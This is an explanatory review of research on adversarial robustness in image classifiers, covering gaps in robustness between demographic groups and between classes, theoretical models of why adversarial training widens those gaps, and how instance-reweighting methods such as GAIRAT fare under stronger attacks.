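### Measuring the bias in networks

To avoid choosing a single budget, Nanda and colleagues plot a separate robustness curve for each group and compare the areas under the curves:

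$$\sigma(P)=\frac{\text{area for } P-\text{area for the rest}}{\text{area for the rest}}$$

The area is the group's average margin, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. If the average is 0.4 for one group and 0.5 for the rest, σ is −0.2, meaning the group's average is 20% smaller. A group with more ordinary errors therefore has a smaller area, even if its correctly classified members are as far from the boundary as those of other groups.

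For neural networks, Nanda and colleagues use two attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, to get upper bounds on the margin. For a lower bound they use randomised smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over many noisy copies of the input. They can then calculate a radius within which the averaged prediction stays the same with high probability. This radius applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and they advise against relying much on comparisons between the two kinds of estimate.

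They checked whether the methods at least agree on which groups are weaker, using 151 groups from five datasets, divided by class, gender or race. In a simple model where they could calculate exact distances, each attack correctly identified whether a group was weaker for 125 groups (83%), and randomised smoothing did so for 101 (67%). In five larger networks, the two attacks agreed with each other 94% of the time. Smoothing agreed with the attacks on about 80% of comparisons on Adience and about 73% on UTKFace, the two face datasets. On CIFAR-100, it agreed with them on 54%, when guessing would give 50%.

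### Results on faces

Nanda and colleagues studied networks that sort photographs of people into age groups, using the datasets UTKFace and Adience. UTKFace also has labels for race and gender, and Adience has labels for gender. The researchers trained six networks on UTKFace and tested them on 4,742 photographs.

In all six networks, photographs of Black people tended to be closer to the decision boundary than other photographs, and photographs of Asian people farther from it. In an example from Nanda and colleagues, a perturbation of length 0.5 changes the predicted age group for a Black woman's photograph, but a perturbation of the same length does not change it for a white man's. Photographs of people aged 40 to 60 were less robust and those of children under 15 more robust in every network, whereas the results for ages 15 to 25 and over 60 varied from one network to another. On Adience,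 robustness barely differed between men and women.

The consistency across networks is the strongest part of this evidence. The size of the gaps is harder to determine, because Nanda and colleagues present them mainly as curves and colour maps, and the curves for different races vary considerably between networks. The networks also had low accuracy, between 66% and 71% on UTKFace and between 46% and 51% on Adience, so ordinary errors affect σ a good deal. Nanda and colleagues say that predicting age from a face is a flawed task, and that they use these datasets only to make a broader point about robustness.

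### Deployed and recent systems

Nanda and colleagues listed deployed models as an open question in their slides, and the same research group soon audited some, using natural noise instead of attacks. In *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021), Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson tested the face detectors of Amazon, Microsoft and Google in May 2021. A face detector finds the faces in a picture so that other systems can identify or analyse them. They took 66,662 photographs from four datasets and altered each in 75 ways, using 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effect and digital distortion at five strengths. They counted an error whenever a detector found a different number of faces in the altered picture than in the original.

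On Adience, the detectors were about 25% more likely to make errors on the two oldest age groups than on the two youngest. On other datasets, errors were about 20% more likely for people with a masculine appearance than a feminine one, about 25% more likely for people with darker skin than lighter skin, and 60% more likely in dim light. Most of these patterns held across the datasets, but on UTKFace the detectors did better on masculine faces.

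*Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022) later added three academic detectors and a different measure of error. The disparities in the commercial detectors were generally at least as large as those in the academic ones.

These results do not show which group is easiest to attack. Noise moves an image in a random direction, while an attack searches for the shortest way across the decision boundary, so the weakest group can differ between the two. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Benz and colleagues, cats were the weakest class under attack, but dogs were the weakest under most kinds of natural corruption.

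Dooley and colleagues wrote in 2022 that research on fairness and adversarial robustness did not yet address commercial platforms. They cited one study of how adversarial noise affects systems that detect gender, age and smiles, but it did not cover face detection.

More recent work has tested attacks on the recognition of individual people. *FairDeFace* (2025) tested methods that people can use to protect their privacy by altering photographs so that face recognition fails. Most of the methods worked least well for Black people, especially Black men. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested attacks that make AI models mistake one public figure for another. These attacks succeeded 62% of the time when both celebrities were white or both were South Asian, but at most 29% of the time when the source or target was Black. The experiment included only ten public figures,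 and the comparison covered three Black, three white and two South Asian people. These groups are too small for meaningful conclusions, according to the paper.

This gap runs in the opposite direction from the one on UTKFace, where photographs of Black people were easier to attack. The two results do not contradict each other, because the tasks, attacks and systems all differ, but they are evidence against treating any group as more vulnerable in general. Robustness is also not always good for the people concerned, since a face that resists attack is harder to impersonate but also harder to hide from a surveillance system.

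### From image classes to people

Xu and colleagues suggest that an adversarially trained face recognition system might protect some ethnic communities less than others. Their experiments can't show this, because they compare classes such as cats and automobiles. A gap between classes shows that the network separates some classes from their neighbours less well than it separates others. The network predicts the class, so each class has its own boundary, and a class that resembles another is likely to have many images near that boundary.

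A system that predicts age has boundaries only between age groups. If Black people's photographs are closer to those boundaries, the reason could be the pictures, the labels, the training data, or the mix of ages in each racial group. Suppose that 20% of children's photographs and 60% of middle-aged people's are attackable, whatever their race. If three quarters of one racial group's photographs show children and the rest show middle-aged people, 30% of them are attackable. In a group with the reverse proportions, 50% are. The groups differ by 20 percentage points only because their mix of ages differs. Robustness on UTKFace does vary with age, so comparing races within each age group would be a useful check.

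Differences in the data also affect how to interpret the results. CIFAR-10's classes are the same size and mostly easy to tell apart by eye. In UTKFace, an algorithm assigned the labels for race, gender and age, and people then checked them. The face datasets were so unbalanced that Dooley and colleagues had to cap the number of photographs per combination of attributes. A smaller group gives a less certain estimate, and its size may also affect how well the network learns to classify its members.

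A gap between groups of people can have consequences that a gap between cats and automobiles does not. If attacks on a face recognition system succeed more often on one group, the same people bear the cost each time, and they can't change their group to avoid it. (Whether a particular gap is unfair is a separate question that depends on how people use the system.)

It is also unclear whether adversarial training widens gaps between groups of people, as it does absolute gaps between classes. The face networks of Nanda and colleagues were trained in the ordinary way, and in their slides they list the effect of robust training on robustness bias as a question for future work.

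## Why adversarial training widens gaps between classes

Xu and colleagues found that adversarial training added many more errors on unperturbed images of cats than of automobiles. Most theoretical explanations of this difference use two-class models that are simple enough to calculate the best decision boundary exactly. Each model depends on a particular property of the classes, such as how spread out or how common they are, so it can explain the gaps on real images only if those images have that property.

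### A compact class and a spread-out class

Xu and colleagues use two equally common classes with Gaussian distributions centred on θ and −θ, where every coordinate of θ equals η. One class has a standard deviation K times that of the other, with K > 1. The classifier is linear, and the attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε, which is smaller than η. All coordinates are equally informative, so the best classifier weights them equally, and the only remaining choice is a threshold for their sum.

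A one-dimensional version shows the effect. The compact class follows N(−1, 1), the spread-out class follows N(+1, 2²), and the classifier assigns every input above a threshold t to the spread-out class. Without an attack, the best threshold is 0.24, where the two density curves cross between the centres. The clean errors are 11% for the compact class and 35% for the spread-out class.

An attacker does the most damage by moving every input a distance ε towards the other class. Training against this attacker is therefore the same as ordinary training on classes whose centres are at −(1 − ε) and 1 − ε, and the best threshold solves

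$$3t^2+10(1-\varepsilon)\,t+3(1-\varepsilon)^2=8\ln 2$$

The table gives the result for three training budgets. The robust errors are always for an attack with ε = 0.5:

| Training budget | Threshold | Clean error, compact | Clean error, spread-out | Robust error, compact | Robust error, spread-out | Average robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 11% | 35% | 23% | 45% | 33.9% |
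| 0.25 | 0.44 | 8% | 39% | 17% | 49% | 33.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 5% | 44% | 12% | 54% | 32.7% |

Adversarial training at ε = 0.5 lowers the average robust error by only 1.2 percentage points but nearly doubles the gap in robust error between classes, from 22 to 42 points. It also makes the spread-out class less robust than it was after ordinary training.

The threshold moves towards the harder class because the compact class has a much steeper density curve. At 0.24, both curves have a height of 0.19, so moving the threshold slightly causes as many errors in one class as it prevents in the other. When the attack brings each centre half a unit closer to the threshold, the compact class's curve rises to 0.30 at this point, while the spread-out class's curve rises only to 0.20. Moving the threshold slightly to the right now prevents about three errors in the compact class for every two it causes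 in the spread-out class. The threshold keeps moving until the two curves are equally high again.

Xu and colleagues used this model to check whether lower overall accuracy alone explains the larger gap. In the example it does not, because the average clean error rises only from 23.0% to 24.2% while the gap in clean error grows from 24 to 39 percentage points. They found the same pattern when they simulated a two-dimensional version of the model, both with logistic regression and with a small neural network.

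In the model, adversarial training lowers the easy class's clean error, but in real networks trained on CIFAR-10 it raised the clean error of all ten classes. Xu and colleagues account for this by adding many non-robust features to the model. A robust classifier has to ignore these features, so its clean error rises on both classes.

The result depends on the difference in spread between the two classes. If K were 1, they would be mirror images, and the threshold would stay at 0 for every budget. *DAFA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared the variance of each CIFAR-10 class with its robust accuracy in networks trained with TRADES, and found no apparent correlation. Ten classes are too few to rule out a weak relationship, but this is evidence against spread as the main reason cats do badly.

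### Training against larger attacks

If attacks move the boundary towards the harder class, training against larger attacks should move it farther. In 2022, Ma, Wang and Liu, in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, tested this by training three types of network on CIFAR-10 with budgets from 4/255 to 16/255. They then attacked all of them at 16/255 and 20/255. The table gives robust accuracy for a ResNet50 under FGSM, the one-step attack, at 16/255:

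| Training budget | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| 8/255 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% |
| 12/255 | 8.9% | 13.7% | 50.4% | 60.4% | 39.4% |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% |

Training with a larger budget made the network more robust on average but less robust on cats and deer. The difference in robustness between ships and cats grew from 22 to 55 points. The two-Gaussian model predicts this pattern.

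The evidence from stronger attacks is less clear. Under PGD, the same network's average robust accuracy rose from 3.3% to 23.9% as the training budget grew, and the standard deviation between classes rose from about 2.6 to 12.4 points. But when the average is 3.3%, most classes must be close to zero and cannot differ much. As a share of the average, the standard deviation fell from 79% to 52%. Ma and colleagues report per-class accuracies only under FGSM, so it is uncertain whether cats also lose robustness under a strong attack. Their test budgets are also at least twice the usual 8/255.

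Their main theorem is that for two Gaussian classes, which may differ in spread and in how common they are, the variance between the classes' robust accuracies increases with the training budget. In the first table, for example, the gap grows from 22 to 31 to 42 points.

Ma and colleagues explain the theorem using the special case of two classes with equal spread. This is a poor choice for CIFAR-10 because two such classes differ in error only if one is more common than the other, and CIFAR-10's classes are all equally common.

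They also give a theorem that adversarial training produces a larger gap than ordinary training in this special case. In *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that the theorem's proof has a missing step and a false inequality. The conclusion may still be right, because ordinary training is adversarial training with a budget of zero, and so the conclusion would follow from the main theorem.

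To narrow these gaps, Ma and colleagues add a training-loss penalty that grows with the variance between the classes' average losses under attack. For a ResNet18 trained and attacked with PGD at 16/255, the penalty reduced the standard deviation between classes from about 11.3 to 10.3 points, and average robust accuracy rose from 22.5% to 22.8%. The improvement is small, and they report no error bars.

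### When one class is rarer

To isolate the effect of class size, Hu and colleagues give both classes the same spread and make one of them R times as common as the other. In one dimension, with centres at −1 and +1 and standard deviations of 1, the best threshold is

$$t=\frac{\ln R}{2(1-\varepsilon)}$$

With equally common classes, ln R is 0 and the threshold stays halfway between the centres. If the class at −1 is twice as common, the threshold is 0.35 after ordinary training and 0.69 after adversarial training with ε = 0.5. Adversarial training therefore raises the rare class's clean error from 26% to 38% and lowers the common class's from 9% to 5%, widening the gap from about 17 to 33 points. This happens because the attack makes an input's position weaker evidence of its class, so the best classifier relies more on which class is common.

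With more than one feature, robustness can also raise the error of both classes. Hu and colleagues give an example with four robust features, which average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and 48 non-robust features, which average +0.5 and −0.5. An attacker with a budget of 0.75 can reverse the non-robust features, so the robust classifier ignores them. If the classes are equally common, this raises the clean error of each from about 0.003% to 2.3%. If one class is about 7.4 times as common, the rare class's error rises from under 0.1% to 50%, while the common class's stays below 0.1%. The imbalance therefore causes most of the increase in the rare class's error, but only once robustness has made the features less useful.

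The imbalance result depends on the shape of the Gaussian distribution, whose extreme values are very rare. Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are common. If R is large enough, the best linear classifier assigns every input to the common class with or without robust training, so robust training does not widen the gap. If the centres are far apart, robust training narrows the gap. For example, with centres at −5 and +5, a scale of 1, one class twice as common and a budget of 1, the gap in clean error falls from about 2.3 to 1.8 percentage points.

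Hu and colleagues tested whether images behave like the Gaussian model by making one class 2, 5 or 10 times as common as the other. With a linear classifier on MNIST, adversarial training widened the gap in clean accuracy more as the imbalance grew, as the Gaussian model predicts. With a small network trained to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, adversarial training added almost nothing to the gap at ratios of 5 and 10, because ordinary training already left accuracy on the rare class close to zero. Hu and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 resembles a distribution in which extreme values are common, and their measurements show that its images are more scattered than MNIST's.

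This explanation is uncertain because the CIFAR-10 network had only two linear layers and was much simpler than the networks in the audits of class robustness. However, Hu and colleagues ran extra experiments to rule out too little data or too small a network as the cause.

Imbalance is more likely to matter for unbalanced datasets such as UTKFace than for the full CIFAR-10 dataset.

### Classes that are close together

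Cats may do badly because they resemble other animals. Lee and colleagues tested this by training one robust network on cats and four other animal classes, and another on the same cat pictures and four vehicle classes. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes in the first network and the highest in the second. This is strong evidence that a class's difficulty depends on which other classes the network has to distinguish it from.

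They also trained networks to separate birds from deer, horses or trucks, listed here from closest to birds to farthest. When the other class was farther from birds, accuracy on birds was higher and the gap between the two classes was smaller. Across all CIFAR-10 classes, those with a smaller average distance to the others tended to have lower robust accuracy. This correlation is partly circular, because Lee and colleagues measured the distances in a robust network, and a network that confuses two classes is likely to represent them as similar. The experiment with cats avoids this problem because it changed the other classes directly.

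Their theorems use two Gaussian classes with unequal spread, as in the model of Xu and colleagues, but vary the distance between the centres. As the centres move apart, the error of the more spread-out class and the gap in error between the classes both shrink, with or without an attack. The difference in spread is still essential because, in a two-class problem, each class is equally far from the other, so distance can only enlarge a gap that already exists.

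With three classes, differences in the distances between class centres can be enough to make the error gap grow under attack. Suppose classes C, A and B are equally common, with centres at −3, 0 and +2 and standard deviations of 1. The best boundaries lie halfway between neighbouring centres, at −1.5 and 1. Inputs from A can be misclassified on either side, so A has a clean error of 23%, compared with 16% for B and 7% for C. Under an attack with ε = 0.5, the robust errors for A, B and C are 47%, 31% and 16%, so the gap between A and C grows from 16 to 31 percentage points.

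Adversarial training does not move the boundaries in this example, so the clean errors stay the same. Closeness therefore explains why a class in the middle suffers most under attack, but not why adversarial training also widens the gap in clean accuracy. The loss of non-robust features that Hu and colleagues describe may explain the wider gap. If this loss brought all three centres a quarter closer together, the gap in clean error between A and C would grow from 16 to 23 points. None of these papers tests the combination of close classes and lost features on images.

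### DAFA as a test of the distance explanation

If similar classes are the cause, moving a weak class's boundary with its nearest neighbour should help it while adding the least error to other classes. In the three-class example, moving the boundary between A and B from 1 to 1.2 lowers A's clean error by 4.4 points and raises B's by 5.3. Moving A's boundary with C to get the same benefit for A would raise C's error by 9.0 points.

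DAFA, the training method of Lee and colleagues, applies this idea by giving each class a weight. It starts with 70 passes of ordinary TRADES training, then computes $p_i(j)$, the average probability that the network gives to class j on attacked images of class i. For each pair of classes, it transfers weight from the class with the higher probability of being correct to the other. If i is the weaker class, the amount is

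$$\lambda\,p_i(j)\,p_j(j)$$

where λ sets the overall strength and is 1 for CIFAR-10. Suppose that the network gives attacked cats an average probability of 0.25 for "dog" and 0.03 for "truck", and that its average probability of being correct is 0.3 for cats, 0.5 for dogs and 0.7 for trucks. Cats then gain 0.125 from dogs but only 0.021 from trucks.

DAFA multiplies each class's ordinary classification loss and training budget by the class's weight, so a weight of 1.125 raises a budget of 8/255 to 9/255. Ma and colleagues found that larger budgets widen the gap when every class's budget is raised, whereas DAFA raises the budget for weak classes and lowers it for their stronger neighbours. In the one-dimensional example, training both classes with a budget of 0.5 puts the threshold at 0.68. Training the spread-out class with 0.7 and the compact class with 0.3 moves the threshold to 0.48.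 This lowers the spread-out class's robust error at ε = 0.5 from 54% to 50% and raises the compact class's from 12% to 16%. Lee and colleagues also found that, in networks that separated birds from cats, the class trained with the larger budget had higher clean and robust accuracy.

They tested DAFA with a ResNet18 on three datasets, using a strong attack called adaptive auto attack. STL-10 is another set of photographs in ten classes. The table gives robust accuracy, averaged over three training runs:

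| Dataset | TRADES, all classes | TRADES, worst class | DAFA, all classes | DAFA, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.80% | 21.31% | 49.05% | 30.53% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.60% | 1.33% | 25.08% | 2.33% |
| STL-10 | 31.36% | 7.73% | 29.98% | 10.73% |

On CIFAR-10, the worst class gained 9.2 points, while the average fell by only 0.75 points. Clean accuracy fell slightly, from 82.04% to 81.63%. Most of the gain came from weighting the loss. Weighting alone raised the worst class to 28.10%, while changing only the budgets raised it to 23.64%. The CIFAR-100 result is much weaker evidence, because each class has 100 test images and the gain amounts to about one image.

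The CIFAR-10 result fits the distance explanation, but giving weak classes more weight could help however the weights are chosen. Two of the four other methods in the comparison also did well on the worst class without using similarity between classes. One reached 28.55% on that class, although its average across classes fell to 46.30%. The other reached 27.62% and raised the average to 50.78%, helped by averaging the network's parameters over the course of training.

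Lee and colleagues also compared DAFA with an approach that restrains each class according to its accuracy. DAFA restrained the other animals more and the vehicles less, and it helped cats more with a similar average accuracy. This comparison is closer to a direct test, but a stricter one would give cats the same extra weight in two networks, taking it from the other animals in one and from vehicles in the other.

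### Compact regions under randomised smoothing

Gaps between classes also grow under randomised smoothing, a defence based on noisy copies of each input. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) traces this to the shape of the region the network assigns to each class. If the region is small, most noisy copies of an input in it fall outside, and the smoothed classifier assigns the input to another class.

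They prove that a ball-shaped region of radius R in d dimensions disappears completely once the standard deviation σ of the noise exceeds

$$R\sqrt{c/d}$$

where c is the number of classes. The dimension matters because Gaussian noise has a typical length of σ√d. For CIFAR-10 images and σ = 0.25, this length is about 14, so nearly all noisy copies of an image at the centre of a ball with radius 10 would land outside the ball.

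Smoothing and adversarial training can therefore favour opposite classes in the same data. In the example with classes N(−1, 1) and N(+1, 2²), the best unrestricted classifier assigns only the interval from −3.57 to 0.24 to the compact class, because inputs far to the left are more likely to come from the spread-out class. Smoothing with noise of standard deviation 2 moves the right-hand edge from 0.24 to 0.06, and a standard deviation above about 2.8 removes the interval. Adversarial training of the linear classifier moved the same edge the other way, to 0.68.

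On CIFAR-10, Mohapatra and colleagues compared the worst and best classes of smoothed networks at different noise levels. They used networks with ordinary training and networks trained on noisy images:

| Noise σ | Ordinary training, worst class | Ordinary training, best class | Noise training, worst class | Noise training, best class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 96% | – | – |
| 0.12 | 0% | 100% | 67.8% | 93.4% |
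| 0.25 | 0% | 72% | 55.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.50 | 0% | 98% | 42.4% | 81.9% |
| 1.00 | – | – | 20.8% | 72.8% |

These accuracies were measured without an attack. At σ = 0.5, the network with ordinary training had zero accuracy on more than three quarters of the classes. Training on noisy images prevented this collapse, but the gap still doubled from 26 to 52 points between σ = 0.12 and σ = 1. Keeping the noise low would limit the gap but weaken the guarantees, since the average certified radius of correctly classified images rose from 0.34 to 1.07 over the same range.

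According to Mohapatra and colleagues, noise training helps because it expands compact regions more than others, partly offsetting the shrinkage. With a lot of noise, a compact class's region can expand too far and cover parts of neighbouring classes' regions. Training on 10 or 25 noisy copies of each image, rather than one, usually narrowed the gap a little, but with 50 copies and σ = 0.5, accuracy on the worst class fell to zero.

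It is unclear whether the decision regions of real networks are compact enough for the theorems to apply. Mohapatra and colleagues also prove that unbounded regions shrink if they fit inside a sufficiently narrow cone. For CIFAR-10, the cone's sides may be up to 83.2° from its axis, but in 3,072 dimensions even a cone that wide contains fewer than one in ten billion of all directions. Salvatore and colleagues found that the images an undefended network assigns to one class can vary in nearly all 3,072 directions, which makes it doubtful that its regions fit inside such cones. Mohapatra and colleagues also did not measure whether the classes that lost the most accuracy, such as cats, had the most compact regions.

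## Trials that concentrate training on boundary examples

Unlike DAFA, which changes the training weight of whole classes, most attempts to concentrate adversarial training give more weight to individual examples that an attack can easily flip. These trials are the most direct test of the claim that defence effort is most effective on a few examples.

### The argument for concentration

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that even large networks struggle to fit attacked images. An ordinary network can learn every clean image in CIFAR-10, but the paper's networks still made errors on attacked training images after 100 passes of adversarial training. Adding many more parameters reduced these errors only modestly. A robust network has to give the right answer throughout a neighbourhood of each image, which takes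 much more capacity than getting the image alone right.

Many training images are also safe, because they lie too far from the decision boundary for the attack to change their predicted class. Their number grows during training until they dominate the average loss. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues think this contributes to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test data while still rising on training data. They conclude that the network should use its limited capacity on the images near the boundary. A similar argument applies to computation, since a ten-step attack takes as much of it on a safe image as on a vulnerable one.

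Zhang, Zhu and colleagues add explicit weights to the usual loss. One objection is that the loss already favours vulnerable images, because examples near the boundary have a larger effect on the network's parameters. The researchers reply that a network trained on worst-case perturbations learns to avoid large losses, so the loss no longer separates important images from unimportant ones very well. Their argument also assumes that boundary examples are useful for training, which later trials have questioned.

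### How the methods set their weights

MART, published in 2020, puts extra stress on images that the network misclassifies, or is unsure about, before any attack. For an image x with true class y and attacked version x′, its loss is

$$-\log p_y(x')-\log\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(x')\Big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x'),p(x)\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)$$

where p is the network's predicted probability and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the attack changes the prediction. The weight is 1 − p_y(x), so it is 0.1 for an image whose true class has a probability of 0.9 and 0.7 for one at 0.3. It applies only to the last term. The other terms train the network on every attacked image with equal weight, so no image drops out.

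GAIRAT, the method of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, weights the whole loss. It counts the number of PGD steps κ that an image survives, out of a maximum K of 10, and sets the weight to

$$\omega=\tfrac12\Big[1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)\Big]$$

In the main experiments, λ is 0. For an image that flips at step 1, the expression inside the tanh is 5 × 0.8 = 4, and the weight is 0.9997. For an image that never flips, κ is 10, the expression is −5, and the weight is 0.000045, so the first image counts about 22,000 times as much. Several other experiments use λ = −1, which raises the ratio to over 160,000.

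GAIRAT then rescales the weights in each batch so that they average 1. If a fifth of the images flip at step 1 and the rest never flip, the vulnerable images each get a weight of almost 5 and the others get about 0.0002. In the main experiments, all weights are equal for the first half of training, because the boundary is not yet in a meaningful place. After that, the safe images barely affect training. In *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that about four fifths of CIFAR-10 training images had weights below 0.2 under GAIRAT.

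The step count is a poor measure of distance. *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2022) points out that it depends heavily on the path PGD takes. In *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) give an example in which PGD got stuck after 14 steps, so the image counted as surviving all 50, but a better attack flipped it at step 15. GAIRAT's algorithm also checks the prediction before each step but not after the last, so an image that flips only at the final step, step 10, gets the same tiny weight as one that never flips.

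MAIL, the method of Wang, Liu and colleagues, replaces the step count with a probability margin, PM, which is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability of any other class. Their preferred version computes it on the attacked image. The weight before rescaling is

$$\omega=\frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma(\mathrm{PM}-\beta)}}$$

where γ sets how steeply the weight falls and β sets where it falls. MAIL-AT applies the weight to the whole loss of standard adversarial training. MAIL-TRADES applies it only to the part of the TRADES loss that penalises changes in the prediction, and leaves the loss on clean images unweighted. The two versions also use very different settings:

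| Margin of the attacked image | MAIL-AT weight (γ = 10, β = −0.5) | MAIL-TRADES weight (γ = 2, β = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0.007 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.27 |

MAIL-AT concentrates training on images that the attack drives deep into the wrong class. It gives almost no weight to images that the attack brings just to the boundary, although these may be among the easiest to protect. MAIL-TRADES weights images much more evenly, and its largest possible weight is only about seven times its smallest.

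Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?*, had a different reason for reweighting. They wanted to defend against attackers who pick weak targets, so they multiplied each attacked image's loss by

$$e^{-\alpha\,\mathrm{PM}}$$

At α = 2, an image with a margin of −0.5 gets about seven times the weight of one with a margin of 0.5. The same formula also models the attacker, who chooses each test image with a probability proportional to its weight. This attacker falls between one who receives images at random and one who always picks the weakest image.

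On CIFAR-10, a TRADES network had a robust accuracy of 53.38% under PGD when the attacker chose images at random, but only 19.78% when the attacker favoured weak images with α = 2. Training with the weights raised these figures to 54.10% and 23.62%, so average accuracy under PGD did not fall even though images with large margins had less influence.

The gain against the selective attacker is small, and part of it may not reflect greater robustness. The attacker selects images by the network's confidence. Dividing all the logits by a large constant would bring every margin close to zero, so this attacker would choose almost at random. For the same perturbed images, the TRADES network's score would then rise from 19.78% towards 53.38% without any image becoming safer.

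### Gains under PGD, losses under AutoAttack

In its first results, GAIRAT raised the robust accuracy of a Wide ResNet, a larger network than the ResNet18 used in most trials, from 51.96% to 57.81% on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD. Clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Under a stronger version of PGD, with 40 steps from each of five random starts, the gain in robust accuracy was 4.3 points.

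In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) attacked GAIRAT with a variant of PGD similar to Tian and colleagues', multiplying the logits by 10 before computing the loss. GAIRAT's robust accuracy fell from the 53.76% reported for the end of training to 43.89%. The same change weakened the attack on standard adversarial training, whose accuracy rose from 46.73% to 52.61%. Under the most damaging attack on each network, GAIRAT was less robust than standard adversarial training, with 43.27% accuracy compared with 46.08%.

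Hitaj and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, but Wang, Liu and colleagues did. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over five training runs, with 100 steps of PGD:

| Training method | ResNet18, PGD | ResNet18, AutoAttack | Wide ResNet, PGD | Wide ResNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 48.91% | 44.90% | 49.43% | 48.46% |
| GAIRAT | 54.81% | 33.35% | 58.74% | 40.30% |
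| MAIL-AT | 55.25% | 44.22% | 58.86% | 47.10% |
| MART | 53.50% | 48.40% | 55.61% | 51.40% |
| TRADES | 52.66% | 48.10% | 54.88% | 53.40% |
| MAIL-TRADES | 53.68% | 50.60% | 57.40% | 53.90% |

On the ResNet18, GAIRAT gains 5.9 points under PGD and loses 11.6 under AutoAttack. So of the 10,000 test images, at least about 1,150 that standard training protects are vulnerable under GAIRAT. MAIL-AT gains even more under PGD and loses slightly under AutoAttack. MAIL-TRADES improves on TRADES under both attacks, but its gain under AutoAttack falls from 2.5 points on the ResNet18 to 0.5 on the Wide ResNet.

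MART's advantage over standard training depends on how good the standard training is. Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, obtained 47.92% under AutoAttack from a ResNet18 with standard adversarial training, three points more than Wang, Liu and colleagues did. MART reached 47.61% in the same comparison, so its gain of 3.5 points disappeared. (For MAIL-AT, this later comparison repeats the earlier paper's robust accuracies to the decimal. Set beside the stronger baseline, they make MAIL-AT look 3.7 points worse than standard training, when the difference within the original trial was only 0.7.)

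Zhang, Zhu and colleagues partly acknowledged the problem, noting that GAIRAT does not defend equally well against all attacks. They left its drop to around 40% under the Carlini-Wagner attack for future work. They also reported an AutoAttack result that seems to favour their approach. With 500,000 extra training images, a variant of their method scored 59.64%, compared with 59.53% for the method it modified.

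This variant, however, trains on two attacked versions of each image, one made with PGD and one with the Carlini-Wagner attack, and gives them weights of ω and 1 − ω. A safe image therefore keeps its full weight, and only the balance between the two attacks changes. The result is weak evidence about GAIRAT itself, and the gain of 0.11 points is negligible.

### Why the weaker attack fails

Multiplying the logits by 10 does not change any prediction, so GAIRAT's network must have been vulnerable before the scaling. Hitaj and colleagues conclude that the reweighting masks the gradients that PGD relies on. Running PGD for more steps, even 200 small ones, did little to reveal the vulnerability.

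Small differences between logits can misdirect PGD. Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat logits of 0.6 for "cat", 0.5 for "dog" and 0.1 for "truck". The probabilities are 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24. To raise the loss, PGD pushes the cat logit down and the other two up in proportion to their probabilities, so 40% of the upward push goes to "truck". But "dog" is much closer to overtaking "cat", and the attack succeeds if any one wrong class does so. If the logits are multiplied by 10, the probabilities become 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005, and 98% of the upward push goes to "dog".

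GAIRAT could produce such logits because it stops training on an image once the image withstands ten steps of PGD. Standard training keeps pushing the network towards greater confidence in the true class. GAIRAT almost removes that pressure, so the true class's logit may stay only just far enough above the others to withstand the attack used in training.

Other attacks give results that fit this explanation. The Carlini-Wagner loss compares the true class's logit with only the highest rival logit, rather than with those of several classes. Attacking with this loss lowers the GAIRAT ResNet18's accuracy to 39.86%, compared with 54.81% under PGD, while the network with standard training keeps 51.61%. Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues also tried Square, the gradient-free search from AutoAttack, on its own. Such an attack should normally be weaker than PGD, and it was weaker against a Wide ResNet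 with standard training, leaving 60.12% accuracy compared with 54.45% under PGD. But it was stronger than PGD against GAIRAT, leaving 51.97% compared with 57.09%, which is a common sign that the gradients are misleading.

The original design for combining GAIRAT's weights with TRADES applies the weights to the loss on clean images and keeps the penalty for changing the prediction at full strength for every image. That penalty does not reward confidence in the true class, so a prediction that gives every class nearly equal probability can satisfy it. Gao and colleagues found that this version scored 60.90% under PGD but 35.29% under AutoAttack, where ordinary TRADES scored 48.15%. Wang, Liu and colleagues measured a smaller fall, to 44.40%. MAIL-TRADES instead keeps the clean loss at full strength and weights the penalty, and its gain persists under AutoAttack. Safe images may therefore still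 need a full-strength loss that rewards the correct label, even if the network needs less training on attacked versions of them. The two methods also differ in how steep their weights are, so this comparison can't confirm that explanation.

### Giving weight back to the safe images

Gao and colleagues suggest that neglecting safe images is also dangerous because safety depends on the attack. They ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by vulnerability to PGD and to the Carlini-Wagner attack, and the most vulnerable fifth differed between the two rankings. An image given less weight in training because it survives PGD may still be misclassified under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

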